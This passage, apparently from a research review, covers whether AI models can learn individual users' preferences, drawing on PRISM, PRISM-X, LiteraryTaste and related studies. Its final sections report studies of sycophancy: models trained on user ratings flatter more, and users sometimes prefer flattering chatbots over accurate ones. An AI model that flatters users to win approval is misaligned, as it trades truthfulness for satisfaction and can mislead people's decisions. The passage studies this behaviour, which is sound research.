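Participants' reasons for their choices show a limit to this self-knowledge. Participants who said they chose a response because it was informative usually also rated it as informative, but the reasons were only weakly related to measurable features of the text. Longer responses tended to seem more informative, so people may accurately report an impression without knowing what produced it. Participants gave their reasons and ratings together after the conversation, so the two may match partly because both reflect an overall opinion of the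 response.

### Too little data about each person

Even people who know their own preferences may not reveal enough for a model to learn them. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people reward longer responses. If these differences follow a normal distribution, the estimates imply that about 9% of people would prefer shorter responses, other things being equal.

But identifying those people is very hard when the median participant had six conversations. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the person's preferences from each. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.02. When the researchers simulated people whose preferences did differ by the estimated amounts, the correlations were still no higher than 0.044. With so few conversations, the correlation would therefore be near zero even if everyone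 had consistent preferences.

The same problem appeared when they predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike was right for 65.8% of pairs. Of the kinds of personal information they tried, written feedback in other conversations helped most, improving accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Stated priorities gave no detectable improvement, and demographic information made predictions worse. Replacing the model with a more flexible one that still treated everyone alike improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

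The dataset's age limits how well these figures apply to current AI. The models date from late 2023 and had instructions to keep answers under 50 words, so people might reward length less when answers run to several pages.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 of the same people again in September 2025 to test whether their old ratings could be used to produce AI models they preferred. The participants talked to four versions of Llama, an openly available model from Meta, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose each version after one response, and how its later ratings and hypothetical subscription value differed from the standard version's.

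| Version of the model | Chosen first | Rating, out of 100 | Weekly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | – | – |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Also adapted to the person's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on everyone's feedback produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Adapting to the individual added only 1.5 points. This is consistent with the small gains that Chen and colleagues found, but the two studies share participants and training data, so they are not independent.

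The written descriptions made the model less popular, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of stated preferences, because some descriptions contained only facts such as age, gender and employment, and others mixed what people had said they wanted with what they had rated highly. The version with descriptions also gave shorter responses. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, it was no longer significantly less likely to be people's favourite. They also note that descriptions may work better with larger models than the ones they used.

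Changing preferences probably don't explain the result. When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Some may have agreed because the words were their own. Nearly half made edits, but the edits were usually small.

Kirk and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to role-play each participant. It reproduced the group's ranking of the four versions almost exactly, but identified an individual's favourite only 40% of the time when it could read that person's conversations. It was much more reliable for averages than for individuals, like the snack corrections, which worked for groups of buyers.

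### Whether more choices help

In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 readers completed a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then chose the literary passage they preferred from each of 100 pairs. Each passage was about 150 words long. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices reportedly predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy, and training on only 15 choices gave about 70%. The best method based on survey answers reached about 62%.

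The gap seems to show that choices contain far more information than survey answers, but the 75.8% is probably too high. Chung and colleagues tested the model on the ten remaining pairs after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. If the tests were independent, a model that guessed at random would score about 74% this way. The real inflation should be smaller because successive versions of a model make similar predictions. The paper gives no way to measure it.

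Other results in the paper show a much smaller gap. A simpler statistical model that didn't involve picking the best round was about 62% accurate when trained on a reader's own choices. OpenAI's o4-mini was about 61% accurate with either the survey answers or a summary of the reader's choices. The advantage of choices therefore depends heavily on the method used to learn from them.

The survey may also have asked the wrong questions. Many items concerned genres, reasons for reading and hours spent on hobbies, which do little to predict whether someone will like a particular paragraph. Chung and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that they had too few readers and that survey answers may contain contradictory information. The number of readers matters because a model that learns how survey answers relate to taste has only 60 people to learn from, however many passages each person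 reads.

Some tastes may also be hard to describe in any survey. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 317 million judgments made outside the laboratory, such as votes on stories and decisions to accept academic papers. They compared models trained directly on the texts with models that could use only criteria expressed in words or computer code. In humour, creative writing and peer review, the criteria captured 61–85% of the shared preference that the models trained on the texts could predict, and they captured more in fields such as coding and law.

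Claude may have been able to describe people's lottery choices so well because a lottery consists of a few amounts and probabilities, while a story has qualities that are much harder to list. But Spangher and colleagues measured the tastes of groups and treated personal taste as part of the noise, so their percentages don't show how well an individual could describe what they like.

### What counts as the right answer

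Ellis and Huang scored their agents against choices that could determine what participants earned. In PRISM, PRISM-X and LiteraryTaste, participants' pay did not depend on which response or passage they preferred. Like most feedback used in AI training, these ratings and picks are closer to stated preferences than to revealed ones, although papers on these datasets call them revealed preferences.

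Kirk and colleagues asked participants how much they would hypothetically pay for each version of the model. In 72% of cases, participants said they would pay the most for the version they had rated highest. The version they wrote to first, or wrote to most, during the conversations matched their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. It isn't clear that behaviour is the better guide here, because people may write more to a model that has misunderstood them.

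Within a single session, participants' ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time. A prediction that matches 60% of someone's rankings could therefore be close to the best possible.

The choice of ground truth matters especially for flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. In their own studies, about 400 people discussed policy questions or got feedback on emails, each with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time when a simulated user pushed back against its answers, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

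This doesn't show that people were wrong about valuing truth. The survey and the ratings came from different people. The policy discussions concerned matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, so participants had little chance to notice which version was more accurate. They may have disliked the more accurate version's manner without preferring false answers. The versions told to flatter also scored no higher than the ordinary one.

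Two studies asked people which chatbot they wanted to keep using, and got different results. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They picked the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

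In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions, such as how to invest or share money, and let them consult a chatbot on some of these. Participants then had an incentive to say truthfully whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision. They found a more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also wanted it less for later decisions, though the evidence for that is weak.

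The results may differ because people want sympathy from a conversation and information from an adviser. The studies also made different comparisons. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment already gave 63% more arguments for the participant's initial view than against it, so they were testing whether people wanted even more agreement. They suggest that current models may already provide about as much agreement as users like.

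Training on ratings can make models more flattering. In PRISM-X, the versions trained on people's feedback flattered more than the others, and participants rated more flattering responses higher. None of these studies followed people long enough to find out whether they still preferred flattery after acting on the advice.
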